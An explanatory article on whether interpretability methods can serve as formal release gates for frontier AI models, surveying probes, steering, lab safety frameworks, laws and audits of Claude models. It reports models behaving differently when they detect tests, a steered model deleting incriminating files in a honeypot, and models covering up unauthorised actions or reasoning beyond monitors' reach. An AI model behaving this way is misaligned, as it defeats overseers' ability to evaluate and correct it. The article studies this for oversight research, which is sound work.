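# Can interpretability findings serve as formal go/no-go gates in frontier model development?

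## What is a go/no-go gate, and what counts as an interpretability finding?

A go/no-go gate is a decision point at which work may proceed only if it meets stated criteria. Product developers have used gates since the 1980s, and companies that build frontier AI models, the most capable general-purpose models of their time, now hold safety reviews at several points between the start of training and public release. Interpretability is the branch of AI research that studies what happens inside a model. Most safety tests are instead behavioural, meaning they judge a model only by what it says and does. These tests are informative only if the model acts in the test as it would in use. Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026) point out in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* that this assumption can fail when a model infers that it is being evaluated. A measurement taken inside the model might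 show what its behaviour hides. Whether such a measurement could serve as a gate criterion set in advance depends on what a gate requires and what interpretability methods produce.

### The parts of a gate

Much of the vocabulary comes from product development. Robert Cooper devised the Stage-Gate method in the 1980s, according to KTN's innovation guide *Stage-Gate*. A team finishes a stage of work and brings an agreed set of deliverables to the gate, where reviewers test them against agreed criteria. In the guide's example, the deliverable is a forecast of market growth and the criterion is compound growth of 6% or better. The method's website, Stage-Gate, lists four decisions: go, kill, hold, or recycle, which means sending the project back for more work. Senior managers staff the gate because they are also deciding on further investment, according to the handbook chapter *The Stage-Gate®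 Product Innovation System*.

For an AI model, a gate needs five parts:

1. a question that the gate exists to answer;
2. a measurement that bears on the question;
3. an acceptance criterion, meaning a measurable condition, fixed before the test, that a result must meet to count as a pass;
4. an action tied to each possible result, including a result that turns out to be unusable;
5. a person with the authority to enforce the action.

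Authority is the easiest part of a gate to leave vague. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, the company's rules for severe risks, had an internal Safety Advisory Group recommend safeguards. The advisers had the expertise, but OpenAI's leadership could approve or reject their recommendations, and a committee of the board oversaw the decisions. The board committee has more influence than the advisers. Its chair, Zico Kolter, testified in court that the committee had twice "formally requested a delay of models". Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign that follows OpenAI's restructuring, treats this as limited evidence that the oversight works. But such a request is a gate only if the company has to comply with it.

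### Advisory evidence

Most information that decision makers receive about a release is advisory, so they can weigh it as they like. Suppose an interpretability team tells a release committee that a new model seems to suspect it is being tested during safety evaluations. The committee asks some questions, considers the report along with the benchmark scores and the launch date, and decides. The report may well change the decision, but no rule requires the committee to act on it.

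*Interpretability Can Be Actionable* (Orgad, Barez and colleagues, 2026) makes a related distinction between insights, the outputs of interpretability work, and actions, the decisions people would not have made without those insights. It rates proposed actions by how concrete they are, from "could inform safety research" to an exact specification, and by how much evidence there is that they help. A finding can support an action that rates highly on both scales and still be only advisory. With a gate, developers also commit to how they will act on the result before they know it.

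That commitment takes away some of the committee's flexibility. Without a binding gate, a committee can act on a surprise that no criterion covers, and it can disregard a reading from an instrument that has obviously malfunctioned. But it can also explain away a reading that is merely inconvenient. A gate is meant to prevent that, and the loss of flexibility is worthwhile only if the measurement deserves trust.

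### Where a gate could sit

Training a frontier model starts with pretraining, in which the model learns to predict text from a very large collection. Reinforcement learning follows, in which the model attempts tasks and training strengthens whatever scored well. Developers save copies of the model, called checkpoints, along the way, so at a gate during training they could examine a checkpoint and decide whether to continue the run. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026) says that structured safety documentation should be required before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. It describes full safety cases, which are structured, evidence-based arguments that a system is acceptably safe, as something to build towards.

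Access to a model widens in two steps after training. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November 2026, separates research, internal deployment and external deployment, and a model must pass a safety review before moving from one to the next, according to 日本時事新聞's Japanese news summary *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026). Internal deployment is a significant step because staff begin to use the model for real work outside its sealed research environment, where it can reach the internet, the company's Slack messages and its source code. Before this step, OpenAI tests the model's alignment (whether it behaves as its developers intend) and how easily monitors can follow what it is doing. Public release involves further evaluations and, for the most capable models, outside testers.

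A gate can also apply after use has begun, to determine whether access continues. OpenAI needed such a gate in July 2026, when limited staff use of a model built for long tasks exposed new kinds of failure that pre-deployment evaluations had missed, and the company paused access (OpenAI, *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models*, 2026).

### What the instruments read

An interpretability finding is a claim about a model that rests on its activations or weights, and not only on its outputs. Activations are the long lists of numbers that a language model works on between taking in words and producing them, and Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) uses this usual name. A model processes text in a stack of layers, and researchers can copy out the activations at any layer and at any token (a word or piece of a word). Weights are set during training and then stay the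 same for every input. By this definition, reading the reasoning that a model writes before its answer is a behavioural test, since that reasoning is also output.

*Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai et al., 2025) distinguishes two approaches. Researchers can start from a concept and look for how the network represents it, or they can break the network into parts and work out what each part does. The first approach suits a gate because a gate has a fixed question. The second is better at finding problems that nobody had thought to ask about.

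A probe is a small classifier that reads one property from a model's activations. Heidari and colleagues built theirs from 16 pairs of prompts. In each pair, one prompt told the model that it was talking to a real user, and the other told it that it was talking to an AI evaluator. They recorded the activation at the last token of each prompt, subtracted the evaluator version from the user version, averaged the 16 differences and scaled the result to length one to get a direction, v. For a new prompt x with activation a(x), the probe's score is a single number, the projection s(x) = a(x) · v. A low score means that the activation looks more like those from the evaluator prompts. Sharkey and colleagues stress that probes detect correlations, so a high or low score does not establish that the model uses the information.

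A sparse autoencoder is a network that learns to rebuild activations from a large dictionary of features, using only a few features at a time. No one specifies the features in advance. After training, a person or another model reads the texts that activate a feature most strongly and gives it a label, such as "deception" or "exam question". The output is a labelled feature with a measurement of how strongly it is active. The label is an interpretation that can be wrong, and the dictionary may have no feature for the property that matters.

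Steering changes a model's activations instead of reading them. Researchers add or subtract a multiple of a direction at one or more layers while the model writes, then observe how its behaviour changes. When Heidari and colleagues pushed models towards the evaluator side of their probe's direction, the models referred more often or more openly to being under test. This is causal evidence that the probe alone could not give. Strong steering can also damage a model's output, and one model returned empty answers at some settings.

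A natural language autoencoder describes a model's activations in prose. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, build one from copies of the model under study. One copy, the verbaliser, receives an activation and writes a description of it. Another, the reconstructor, tries to rebuild the activation from the description alone. Training rewards the pair for keeping the squared distance between the original and rebuilt activations small, and the trained pairs recover 60 to 80% of the variation in the activations. This objective does not directly reward true statements. The descriptions become more informative during training, but they also contain invented details, and Anthropic advises corroborating them by other methods before fully trusting them.

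### From a finding to a pass mark

Choosing a cut-off turns a probe score into a pass/fail test. *Evaluation Awareness Scales Predictably in Open-Weights Large Language Models* (Chaudhary, Su and colleagues, 2025) uses a standard formula, Youden's J, to set the cut-off for a probe that distinguishes test prompts from deployment prompts. The formula minimises the sum of the share of test prompts the probe misses and the share of deployment prompts it wrongly flags. Weighting these two error rates equally is a policy choice, and a company deciding on a release might not agree with it. A company using the probe as a gate would also have to set the cut-off on different prompts from those the gate is later applied to.

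Steering results can be converted in much the same way, by taking the difference between two rates. A feature's strength can also be converted, once someone has checked the feature's label.

When an interpretability method produces prose descriptions, developers have to make several further choices to turn them into a number that a gate can use. To measure how often Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 model internally suspected a test, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues picked 50 random tokens from each transcript, generated a description for each token, and had a grading model decide whether the description referred to an evaluation. They marked the whole transcript as aware if at least one description did. The grading model agreed with two of the researchers on 97% of 186 descriptions, but the results also depend on the counting rule. If a grader wrongly flagged 1% of descriptions, and its mistakes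 were independent, the one-hit rule would flag about 40% of transcripts in which the model suspected nothing. Requiring two hits would reduce that to about 9%, with no change in the model. The researchers call their rule arbitrary and the resulting measure uncalibrated, and they recommend it for comparing one condition with another. That is not enough for an acceptance criterion, which has to specify how much measured awareness is too much.

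### One finding, rewritten as a criterion

Whether the claim "the model represents that it is being tested" is true depends on the instrument used to test it. In the six models that Heidari and colleagues studied, probe scores barely correlated with what the models said about being tested (the rank correlation stayed below 0.19), although at least 93.9% of the answers didn't mention it, which left little to correlate. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026) reports strong probe readings in three model families where steering at a single layer had a negligible effect on behaviour. A criterion has to name a specific probe before the test, because even one model can have many. In *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models*, Nguyen, Hoang and colleagues (2025) trained 480 probes on one model, one for each combination of six datasets and 80 layers, and kept the best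 from each dataset.

An interpretability finding also has to specify the prompts it was tested on. Devbunova (2026), in *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?*, trained a probe in the standard way, to distinguish benchmark questions from ordinary chat, and then rewrote ordinary user requests in the layout of a benchmark. The probe flagged 94.5% of them as tests because it had learned to recognise the layout. A second probe, trained on data in which layout did not predict purpose, flagged 7.2%. That is a large improvement, although the second probe had trained on prompts of the same kinds and the work covers one small model.

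In Devbunova's results, neither probe flagged any of 920 prompts from AdvBench and HarmBench, two collections of harmful requests used to test whether models refuse. The model may have taken the requests for real ones, or the probes may be unable to detect that kind of suspicion. A criterion of "pass if the probe flags few prompts" would pass the model either way, so the gate also needs a check that the probe can still flag prompts of this kind.

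With these repairs, the sentence might turn into the following gate. The numbers are invented for illustration.

| Part | Content |
|---|---|
| Question | Do this model's results on the alignment test suite count as evidence of how it will behave in use? |
| Measurement | One named probe, trained with layout and purpose separated, read at one named layer, on 500 prompts from the suite |
| Acceptance criterion | With the cut-off set beforehand so that the probe flags at most 5% of real user prompts, it flags at most 10% of the suite |
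| Instrument check | The probe flags at least 90% of a reserved set of similar prompts that openly announce a test |
| Action | Pass: the suite's results go into the release decision. Fail: they do not, and release waits for more realistic tests. Failed instrument check: no result, and release waits |
| Authority | A named safety officer outside the product team, who can withhold the release |

Failing this gate would show only that the good results from the test suite are not strong enough evidence for the release decision that relies on them. It would not show that the model is dangerous, because a model can recognise a test and still behave exactly as it would have otherwise. The instrument check is also weaker than it seems, because a model's awareness of a test is probably easier to detect when the test is announced than when the model only privately suspects it.

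### Two ways to be wrong

Any gate can miss a flawed model by passing it, or raise a false alarm by stopping a sound one. The miss rate is the share of flawed models that the test passes, and the false alarm rate is the share of sound models that it flags. In the example, a miss would be a model that behaves well because it recognizes the tests, but doesn't trigger the probe. A false alarm would be a model that doesn't suspect a test, but triggers the probe because of the prompts' layout. Both rates are measured across models rather than prompts, so Devbunova's 94.5% is a warning about the probe but not yet a false alarm rate for a gate.

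A more sensitive cut-off catches more flawed models but also stops more sound ones. Where to set it depends on how much harm each error would do, which changes from stage to stage. A false alarm during training may delay an expensive run for several days while people investigate. A miss before internal use gives a flawed model access to the company's own code, and a miss at release exposes everyone who uses the product to the flaw.

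## Does interpretability decide anything under the labs' present rules?

No frontier lab has published a rule under which an interpretability result alone can block or approve a model. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind can all consider interpretability evidence when they decide whether to train, use or release a model, but the evidence is only advisory. Anthropic has included it in pre-release alignment assessments since Claude Sonnet 4.5 in September 2025. Proposals to give it more weight go back to at least 2023.

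### Proposals from 2023 to 2025

In March 2023 the alignment researcher Evan Hubinger published a post called "Towards understanding-based safety evaluations". Labs and outside testers had begun to check models for dangerous capabilities by giving them tasks. Hubinger supported this work but worried about models that deceive their evaluators. He proposed that developers also be required to show that they understand their models well enough to catch such deception. Interpretability was the obvious way to meet the requirement, but developers could use any method that worked. The post left open how to measure understanding, and without a measure a board or regulator can't tell whether a developer understands its model well enough.

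Anthropic's researchers worked the idea into an argument in November 2024. The company sorts models into AI Safety Levels, or ASLs, with stronger safeguards at each level, and "Three Sketches of ASL-4 Safety Case Components" imagines how it might argue that a very capable model would not sabotage its developers' work. One sketch relies on interpretability. Another relies on control, which means monitoring and restricting the model on the assumption that it may be hostile, and the last asks whether training gave the model any incentive to misbehave. In outline, the interpretability argument runs as follows:

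1. Serious sabotage takes planning, so a model that attempted it would have to reason about deceiving people.
2. That reasoning would appear in the model's activations in a form that researchers can recognise.
3. Researchers confirm that they can recognise it by trying their methods on model organisms, which are models that they have deliberately given a known flaw.
4. They apply the same methods to a large sample of the real model's work, chosen to resemble its actual use, and find no such reasoning.
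5. The model is therefore unlikely to be sabotaging anything in use.

Step 1 fails if a model does harm out of habit, without any plan that looks like deception. Step 2 fails if the model represents its plan in a way that the researchers' tools don't detect. Step 3 matters most for a gate because it is the only step that measures how often the method misses something. Its accuracy depends on the model organisms, since a flaw that researchers train in on purpose may be easier to find than one that arises by accident. Steps 3 and 4 could each have an acceptance criterion, such as the share of model organisms detected and the share of transcripts flagged. But the sketch was a thought experiment, and Anthropic did not commit to either criterion.

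In an April 2025 essay, "The Urgency of Interpretability", Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, set a goal that interpretability could "reliably detect most model problems" by 2027. He wanted something like an MRI scan for models, which would reveal tendencies to lie or seek power and vulnerability to jailbreaks (inputs crafted to get around a model's safeguards). He also expected formal versions of these tests to become a key part of how Anthropic tests and deploys models at ASL-4, which comes close to proposing a gate.

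### The labs' rules in 2026

None of the main rules at the three companies rules out internal evidence, and none sets a pass mark for it.

| Rule | Internal evidence | Pass mark for internal evidence | Who can approve or stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's case on misalignment risk (2025) | Permitted; no method named | None | High-risk cases go to the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust |
| OpenAI's guidelines for training runs (September 2026) | Permitted; not among the listed safeguards | None | Each senior reviewer can veto a run |
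| OpenAI's reviews between research, staff use and release (November 2026) | Permitted; alignment tests and monitoring come first | None published | On severe risks, leadership can reject its advisers' recommendations |
| Google DeepMind's framework (2025) | Permitted; monitoring is part of the standard for misalignment | None | Internal councils approve the response plan |

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy sets out its rules for catastrophic risks. *All the lab's AI safety plans* (2025), a comparison posted on the forum LessWrong, quotes the May 2025 version, which called for an "affirmative case" that identified "the most immediate and relevant risks from models pursuing misaligned goals" and explained how Anthropic had reduced them to acceptable levels. An interpretability team could contribute to this case, but a team could also write all of it using only behavioural tests. The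 policy did not define "acceptable" numerically. High-risk cases went to the board and to the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that elects some of the board's members.

Version 3 of the policy, released in February 2026, relies more on disclosure. Anthropic publishes a risk report every few months on the overall danger from its models. It also keeps a Frontier Safety Roadmap, a list of dated goals that it publicly grades itself on but does not treat as hard commitments. One of the first goals was to develop an internal method for finding jailbreaks in the classifiers that guard against chemical and biological weapons. The method had to do at least as well as all the participants in Anthropic's bug bounty, which pays outsiders to find such weaknesses. *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records the goal as complete in October 2026, ahead of its January 2027 target.

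Anthropic had decided in February what it would compare, which is a strength. But the test was whether the internal findings were "more substantial in aggregate", which takes judgement to decide. The goal concerns safeguards seen from outside, and its text does not make any model's release depend on the result.

OpenAI's guidelines for reinforcement learning runs are closer to a gate. *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, an article by 卜 for the Chinese news site Wallstreetcn, describes the procedure. Before a run starts or continues, the training team has to document how it keeps training from teaching the model bad behaviour, and how it contains and monitors the model. Someone from another team then looks for flaws in the argument, estimates the risk separately and presents both in a dissent report, to which the training team has to respond. The documents go to senior reviewers, any one of whom can veto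 the run. The reviewers include a head or vice-president of research, the head of safety and the chief scientist.

Under the guidelines, a run also pauses automatically if nobody acknowledges a priority alert within a set time. This is a true gate because the condition and the action are fixed beforehand, but the condition is how quickly staff respond, not anything about the model. OpenAI wants monitors with high recall, meaning that they catch nearly all known kinds of misbehaviour even if they raise more false alarms. A monitor that reads activations could raise a priority alert, and an interpretability finding would then stop the run if staff ignored the alert. However, nothing in 卜's account requires OpenAI to use such a monitor.

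Training teams also have to track what OpenAI calls metagaming, when a model works out that it is in a test and adjusts its behaviour. Either a probe or a search through the model's written reasoning could measure this, and OpenAI reports no level of metagaming at which a run must stop. OpenAI is still putting the guidelines into practice. It also acknowledges that it is hard to make safety cases for AI as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power, because new behaviour emerges at each level of capability.

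OpenAI's November account of its stage reviews calls for close monitoring once staff are using a model. Much of that means reading the model's chain of thought, its written reasoning. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* explains that the company expanded this work in August 2026, when early evidence suggested that its upcoming model Astra might reach the Critical threshold for cyberattack capability. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, put the computing overhead of the new monitoring at about 20%. This substantial overhead goes largely into behavioural evidence.

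OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, whose rules Astra was about to test, defines capability thresholds but is much less definite about what evidence it requires once a model crosses one. OpenAI does not deploy a model with High capability until the risks are "sufficiently minimized", and for Critical capability it applies the same standard during development. Interpretability results could help show that a risk is small enough, but the framework lets OpenAI decide how much weight to give them.

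Google DeepMind organises its safety framework around Critical Capability Levels, the points at which a model could cause severe harm without further safeguards. When a model reaches an alert threshold, the company draws up a response plan, which internal councils review and approve. The framework also covers misalignment, including a model that can reason about how to get around its overseers. Under the draft standard, the model should not be able to do this effectively in ways that people cannot monitor. Interpretability could help show that a model meets this standard. But the company calls its misalignment levels "exploratory and intended for illustration only" (quoted in Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025, *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*), so it attaches no explicit criteria for accepting the risk.

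### How firm the commitments are

Stelling and colleagues scored the frameworks of twelve companies against 65 criteria, which they adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. They scored each criterion from 0%, for no mention, to 100%, and gave "we may consider" a lower score than "we will". Anthropic came first with 34% and OpenAI second with 33%. Google DeepMind scored 20%, and the median was 18%.

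Under the study's ideal framework, if a measure of risk reaches a set level, a measure of control must also reach a set level, or development pauses. An interpretability gate would be a measure of control over a model that might be misaligned. The study calls controls of this kind assurance processes, and they are among the weakest parts of the labs' frameworks.

| What a gate would need | How the twelve companies scored |
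|---|---|
| Measurable thresholds for safeguards against misuse | None above 10% |
| Thresholds for assurance against loss of control | Eight at 0%; OpenAI highest at 50% |
| Assurance processes overall | Median 6% |
| A clear policy of halting when controls fall short | Four at 50%; the other eight at 25% or below |
| A promise not to interfere with outside evaluators' findings | All at 0% |

OpenAI scored 50% on assurance thresholds for listing five conditions that safeguards should ensure, including that the model cannot carry out tasks autonomously. These conditions describe how a model should turn out but set no level that a measurement must reach. OpenAI does set a measurable threshold for AI self-improvement. A model crosses it when AI produces a generation's worth of improvement in a fifth of the time it took in 2024 and sustains that pace for several months. The difference is probably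 because people know how to time progress between models but have no agreed unit for misalignment.

In many of the frameworks, it is also unclear who makes the final decision or has a veto. The versions the study assessed let both Anthropic and OpenAI judge their safeguards partly by what competitors do. In its version, Anthropic said it might lower its required safeguards if another developer had already reached the same dangerous capability without equivalent ones. Such an exception could override a strict pass mark even if nobody disputed the measurement.

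These scores rate documents, not practice, so a careful company scores badly if its public rules are brief, and a company with detailed rules scores well even if it ignores them. A framework can also get credit for a threshold that is far too lenient. The Anthropic score is for version 2.2 of its policy, from May 2025, and OpenAI's training guidelines came out later, so neither company's present rules have a score. The study also found that some companies had weakened their commitments from one version to the next without clear justification.

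### What the law requires

California's SB 53 requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework that describes how they assess catastrophic risk and how they review those assessments before deploying a model or using it extensively inside the company. The framework must also cover the risk that a model used internally will circumvent oversight. The law does not specify what kind of evidence developers should use for any of this, so they can comply without examining a model's internals.

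The European Union's AI Act imposes duties on providers of general-purpose models that pose systemic risk, and providers can show that they comply by signing its Code of Practice. Stelling and colleagues explain that signatories must give the EU's AI Office a framework that meets set criteria. The Code's examples of evaluation methods include question sets, red-teaming (deliberate attempts to make a model misbehave) and model organisms. The list is open, and interpretability would be an acceptable addition, but the Code sets no threshold for any measurement of a model's internals.

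OpenAI wrote a separate document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, for these two laws. It covers models OpenAI has released and, for the risk that a model circumvents oversight, some that OpenAI uses only internally. OpenAI (2026) says the *Preparedness Framework* remains the foundation and includes practices beyond what the law requires.

SB 53 allows fines of up to $1 million for each violation of a developer's own framework, although it is still unclear what counts as a violation. This gives developers a reason to keep their promises, but also to make them vague. If a company published a rule that it would not give its staff a model when a named probe flagged more than 10% of its test prompts, an outsider with access to the results could easily see whether the company had broken the rule. It is much harder to prove that a company broke a promise to reduce risk to an acceptable level.

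### Pauses without a criterion

On November 30, 2026, Amodei set out five principles for a federal law in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*: risk assessments, testing and auditing, evaluators embedded in the labs, speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement (AI building better AI without human guidance), and pacing the frontier. The outline includes government power to block risky training. Interpretability is not one of the five principles, but Amodei writes that whether people lose control of a model depends partly on "how well we can look inside it to see what it is actually doing". Risk assessments and audits could draw on interpretability findings, and evaluators with employee-like access might ask to see them.

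A company that passed such checks would still be responsible. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) quotes Amodei as saying that compliance with AI legislation should not protect companies from liability. Mowshowitz agrees, but he doubts the belief behind Amodei's essay that careful engineering and moderate caution can make the risks acceptable.

Anthropic had also voluntarily paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security could keep up (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, adds that the company delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, mainly to secure its model weights and improve the quality of its alignment work. Six weeks is a long time when the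 leading American labs are rarely more than a few months apart. Amodei said that no security incident had prompted the delay and that Anthropic would extend it if necessary.

These costly decisions show that a lab will hold back a model even when no rule forces it to, but they depend on the judgement of the people in charge. Lotz reports no measurement that triggered the delay and no result that would end it. Anthropic's other new measure is to wait 14 days after training a model that "advances the frontier" before using it for research into making later models more capable. The wait is easy to check, but it ends regardless of what anyone has learned about the model.

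Some people in the industry want safety cases to decide whether development continues. A company would have to convince outside auditors that a model will not cause harm or escape human control, and halt development if it could not. Westover (2026), in *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now*, objects that nobody yet knows, even in theory, how to make a compelling case that a model capable enough to be dangerous is safe. Auditors would have to rely on unprincipled judgement under heavy pressure to let work continue, so they would probably approve companies that carry on as before. Westover also thinks that blocking deployments may come too late, since a company's discoveries can leak and do harm even if it never deploys a dangerous model.

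The first objection applies fully to any case that rests on interpretability, because Anthropic's 2024 sketch is still only a sketch. Interpretability might make the auditors' judgement less arbitrary if a measurement had error rates they could look up. Even a good measurement would not address the point about leaks, which concerns security and timing.

### Whether people can still monitor the models

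OpenAI published its own proposal, *People must remain in control of the future*, on the same day as Amodei's essay. The post, by chief executive Sam Altman, president Greg Brockman and the company, argues for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Downes (2026), in *People must remain in control of the future*, quotes its two principles, that the limits should evolve and that labs should have to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before they go beyond each capability threshold. According to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, the first threshold should depend on whether people can still monitor what models do.

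To track capability, OpenAI suggests perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. If the model gives probability pᵢ to the i-th token of a text with N tokens, then

perplexity = exp(−(1/N) × Σ ln pᵢ).

A perplexity of 10 means that the model is, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing among ten equally likely tokens, so lower is better. Labs can compute perplexity exactly if they agree on the text and account for differences in how their models split it into tokens. They could use it to identify when a model had become capable enough to need a check, but not to determine whether people could monitor the model.

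OpenAI has not said where the first limit should be, who would check that labs keep to it or what would happen to a lab that didn't. Downes calls the post a fancy way of saying that there are no limits. That is fair to the current text, since a threshold without a level cannot stop anything. Still, this proposal leaves more room for interpretability than any other current one. To try to show that people can monitor a model, a lab could plant misbehaviour and count how much of it the monitors catch. The monitors might read the model's written reasoning, its activations or both, and the lab would have to report how often each kind fails.

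Written reasoning is becoming harder to rely on for monitoring. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026), writing for Anthropic's interpretability team, reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing down its reasoning. OpenAI has likewise found GPT-6 Astra's chain of thought less monitorable than GPT-5.6 Sol's. If models do more of their reasoning without writing it down, people who read only their outputs will miss more of it. Lindsey gives this as a reason to build, test and deploy monitors that inspect activations directly.

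Anthropic already runs monitors of this kind in production. Lindsey explains that the team long tried to account fully for a model's mechanisms and found this difficult, but has had more success translating internal activity into text. The production monitors are now based on tools that do this. The team also uses interpretability to investigate incidents, including cases in which Claude models attacked real computer systems or tried to cover up actions they were not allowed to take. Google DeepMind's interpretability team had made a similar move from full reverse-engineering to practical problems by December 2025 (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025, *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*).

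The team says the monitors are not yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. They can catch some things that other safeguards miss, but Anthropic should not rely on them to catch a problem that nothing else would. A gate that approved models because an internal monitor had flagged nothing would be relying on it in that way. Lindsey's update appeared less than a month before the 2027 date that Amodei had set for detecting most model problems.

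## What has interpretability found that behavioural tests missed?

Interpretability's main finding in frontier models that behavioural tests missed is that the models often represent internally that they are being tested without mentioning it. In one model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, suppressing these representations made misbehaviour slightly more common. Anthropic ran the audits behind these findings on its own models, published no pass mark for them beforehand, and went ahead with the models.

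### Claude Sonnet 4.5

Before releasing Claude Sonnet 4.5 in September 2025, Anthropic tested it on 100 honeypots, which are invented scenarios that tempt a model to misbehave. In one, the model plays a company's assistant whose misconduct is about to come to light, and it can delete the incriminating files while logging is switched off. Sonnet 4.5 took a misaligned action in none of the 100 scenarios, compared with about 11% for its predecessor, Claude Sonnet 4. But according to Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card*, it also remarked on being tested in over 80% of them, so it may have behaved well only because it recognised the tests. Apollo Research, an outside organisation that tested the model, said the low deception rates might be "at least partially driven by its evaluation awareness" (Fortune, 2025).

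Anthropic's interpretability team used steering to separate the two explanations. The team gathered 14 directions in the model's activations that might represent awareness of being tested. Ten were sparse autoencoder features with labels such as "Fake or suspicious content". The other four came from contrasting pairs of prompts, such as one that introduced a fictional scenario and one that introduced a real one. The team suppressed each direction in turn, at every token, and reran the honeypots.

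Suppressing any of the 14 directions made the model mention tests less often. Suppressing some of them also brought back misaligned actions, at a rate of 8–9% in the worst case and between 0% and 5% in most others. As a control, the team steered along ten random features at the same strength, and the model took no misaligned actions.

The perfect score was therefore partly a product of the test. Sonnet 4.5 was probably still better behaved than Sonnet 4, but by less than the raw scores suggested. In 50 scenarios about sabotaging research, steering raised its misbehaviour to a few percent, while Sonnet 4 had misbehaved in over 40% without any steering. In a set of scenarios about financial crime, Sonnet 4.5 mentioned a test only 10% of the time, and it still never misbehaved under steering. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, by Google DeepMind's interpretability team, goes too far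 in concluding that the tests were measuring evaluation awareness and not alignment. Anthropic adds that the model need not have been scheming, since noticing a test could remind it of its principles.

The result also depended on when the team examined the model. An earlier snapshot of Sonnet 4.5 mentioned tests less often but reacted more strongly to steering, and with some directions it misbehaved more than Sonnet 4. A gate applied during training could therefore have led to a different decision from one applied at release.

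### Why the 8% is hard to use

Strong steering can damage a model's output, so Anthropic's team tuned the strength by hand to get the largest effect without obvious damage, and threw out transcripts that a classifier marked as garbled. The 8–9% is therefore the highest result from 14 directions, at a strength the team chose after seeing its effect. This approach is sensible for finding a problem, but it gives a poor measurement for a gate, because a team that preferred a lower number could stop at a weaker setting and defend that choice just as well.

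Damage from steering can also be too subtle for a filter to catch. In the scenario with the incriminating files, the steered model did its routine tasks and then deleted the files without discussing the deletion. Unsteered models that misbehave in such scenarios usually reason about it first. Anthropic suggests that steering may have pushed the model into taking every available action without thinking about ethics, or may have slightly impaired its reasoning. If either explanation is right, the deletion is weak evidence of how the model behaves when it believes a situation is real.

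The random controls only partly answer this objection. They matched the strength of the sparse autoencoder features, but the team scaled the four directions from prompt pairs separately. Google DeepMind's team reports that a direction from a single pair worked best, so the largest effect may have the least closely matched control. A direction could also represent something besides awareness. Anthropic thinks this unlikely because its prompt pairs don't refer to good or bad conduct. However, *White-Box Interpretability*, a third-party summary of later work on Claude Mythos Preview, describes steering with positive emotions that made destructive actions more common. Evidently, a direction with no obvious connection to tests can change how often a model misbehaves.

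Anthropic also looked for the effect without steering, by checking whether the strength of four awareness features predicted which of 1,000 responses from the earlier snapshot were misaligned. Among responses that did not mention a test, the features predicted misalignment only slightly better than chance. This measurement is closer to what a gate would use, because it does not alter the model, but the features explain only a small part of the behaviour.

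Anthropic released Sonnet 4.5 and called it very likely one of the most trustworthy systems yet. The nearest thing to a standard was the comparison with Sonnet 4. A company could easily turn that comparison into an acceptance criterion, such as "under steering, no worse than the previous model", but a bad model would meet it if the previous one was just as bad. The audit affected Anthropic's advice, if not its decision to release the model. The company called for more realistic tests and recommended making audits of model internals a standard part of safety evaluation before release.

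### Claude Opus 4.6

The audit of Claude Opus 4.6 used natural language autoencoders, which turn activations into written descriptions. Its clearest success was in explaining a problem that had little to do with alignment. Early versions of the model sometimes answered English prompts in Russian, Arabic or another language. In one case, the descriptions suggested that the model was already representing the user as a native Russian speaker before the prompt mentioned vodka. When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues replaced the vodka with champagne, the model still answered in Russian. They suspected a fault in the training data and found prompts that had been translated into English but paired with answers in the original language. This is an unusually good check on an interpretability finding because anyone can look for the fault in the training data.

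In another case, the researchers rigged a calculation tool to return 492 for a problem whose answer was 491. Opus 4.6 told the user 491 and didn't mention the discrepancy, although its instructions required it to report tool results accurately. This looks like deception from the outside, but the descriptions suggested that the model had worked out the answer before calling the tool and trusted its own figure. An attribution graph, which estimates how much different internal features contribute to an output, supported that account. The descriptions did refer to deception, but only at the point where the model gave its answer. The researchers took this to mean that the model had noticed the mismatch, not that it had planned to deceive. A gate that simply counted references to deception might have raised a false alarm.

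The finding most relevant to a gate is that a model may recognise a test without saying so. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues applied their one-hit measure of unspoken awareness to 16 evaluations. It flagged more than 5% of transcripts on 10 of them, and on 7 of those 10 the model never mentioned being tested. For SWE-bench Verified, a set of programming problems, the commentary *What Claude Thinks But Doesn't Say* gives the share flagged as 26%. To check for false positives, the team also applied the measure to 50 transcripts of Anthropic staff using the company's coding tool. It flagged two, both conversations about designing evaluations.

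Two flags in 50 transcripts are compatible with a true background rate of about 0.5% to 14%, so a reading of 26% is clearly above background, but 6% may not be.

Nobody can observe what a model believes, so the researchers checked whether their measure changed as expected. On six evaluations, steering Opus 4.6 towards awareness raised the measure and steering away lowered it. They also had Claude rewrite the prompts of eleven evaluations to make them seem more realistic, and the measure fell or stayed the same on all eleven, though some of the changes were within the noise.

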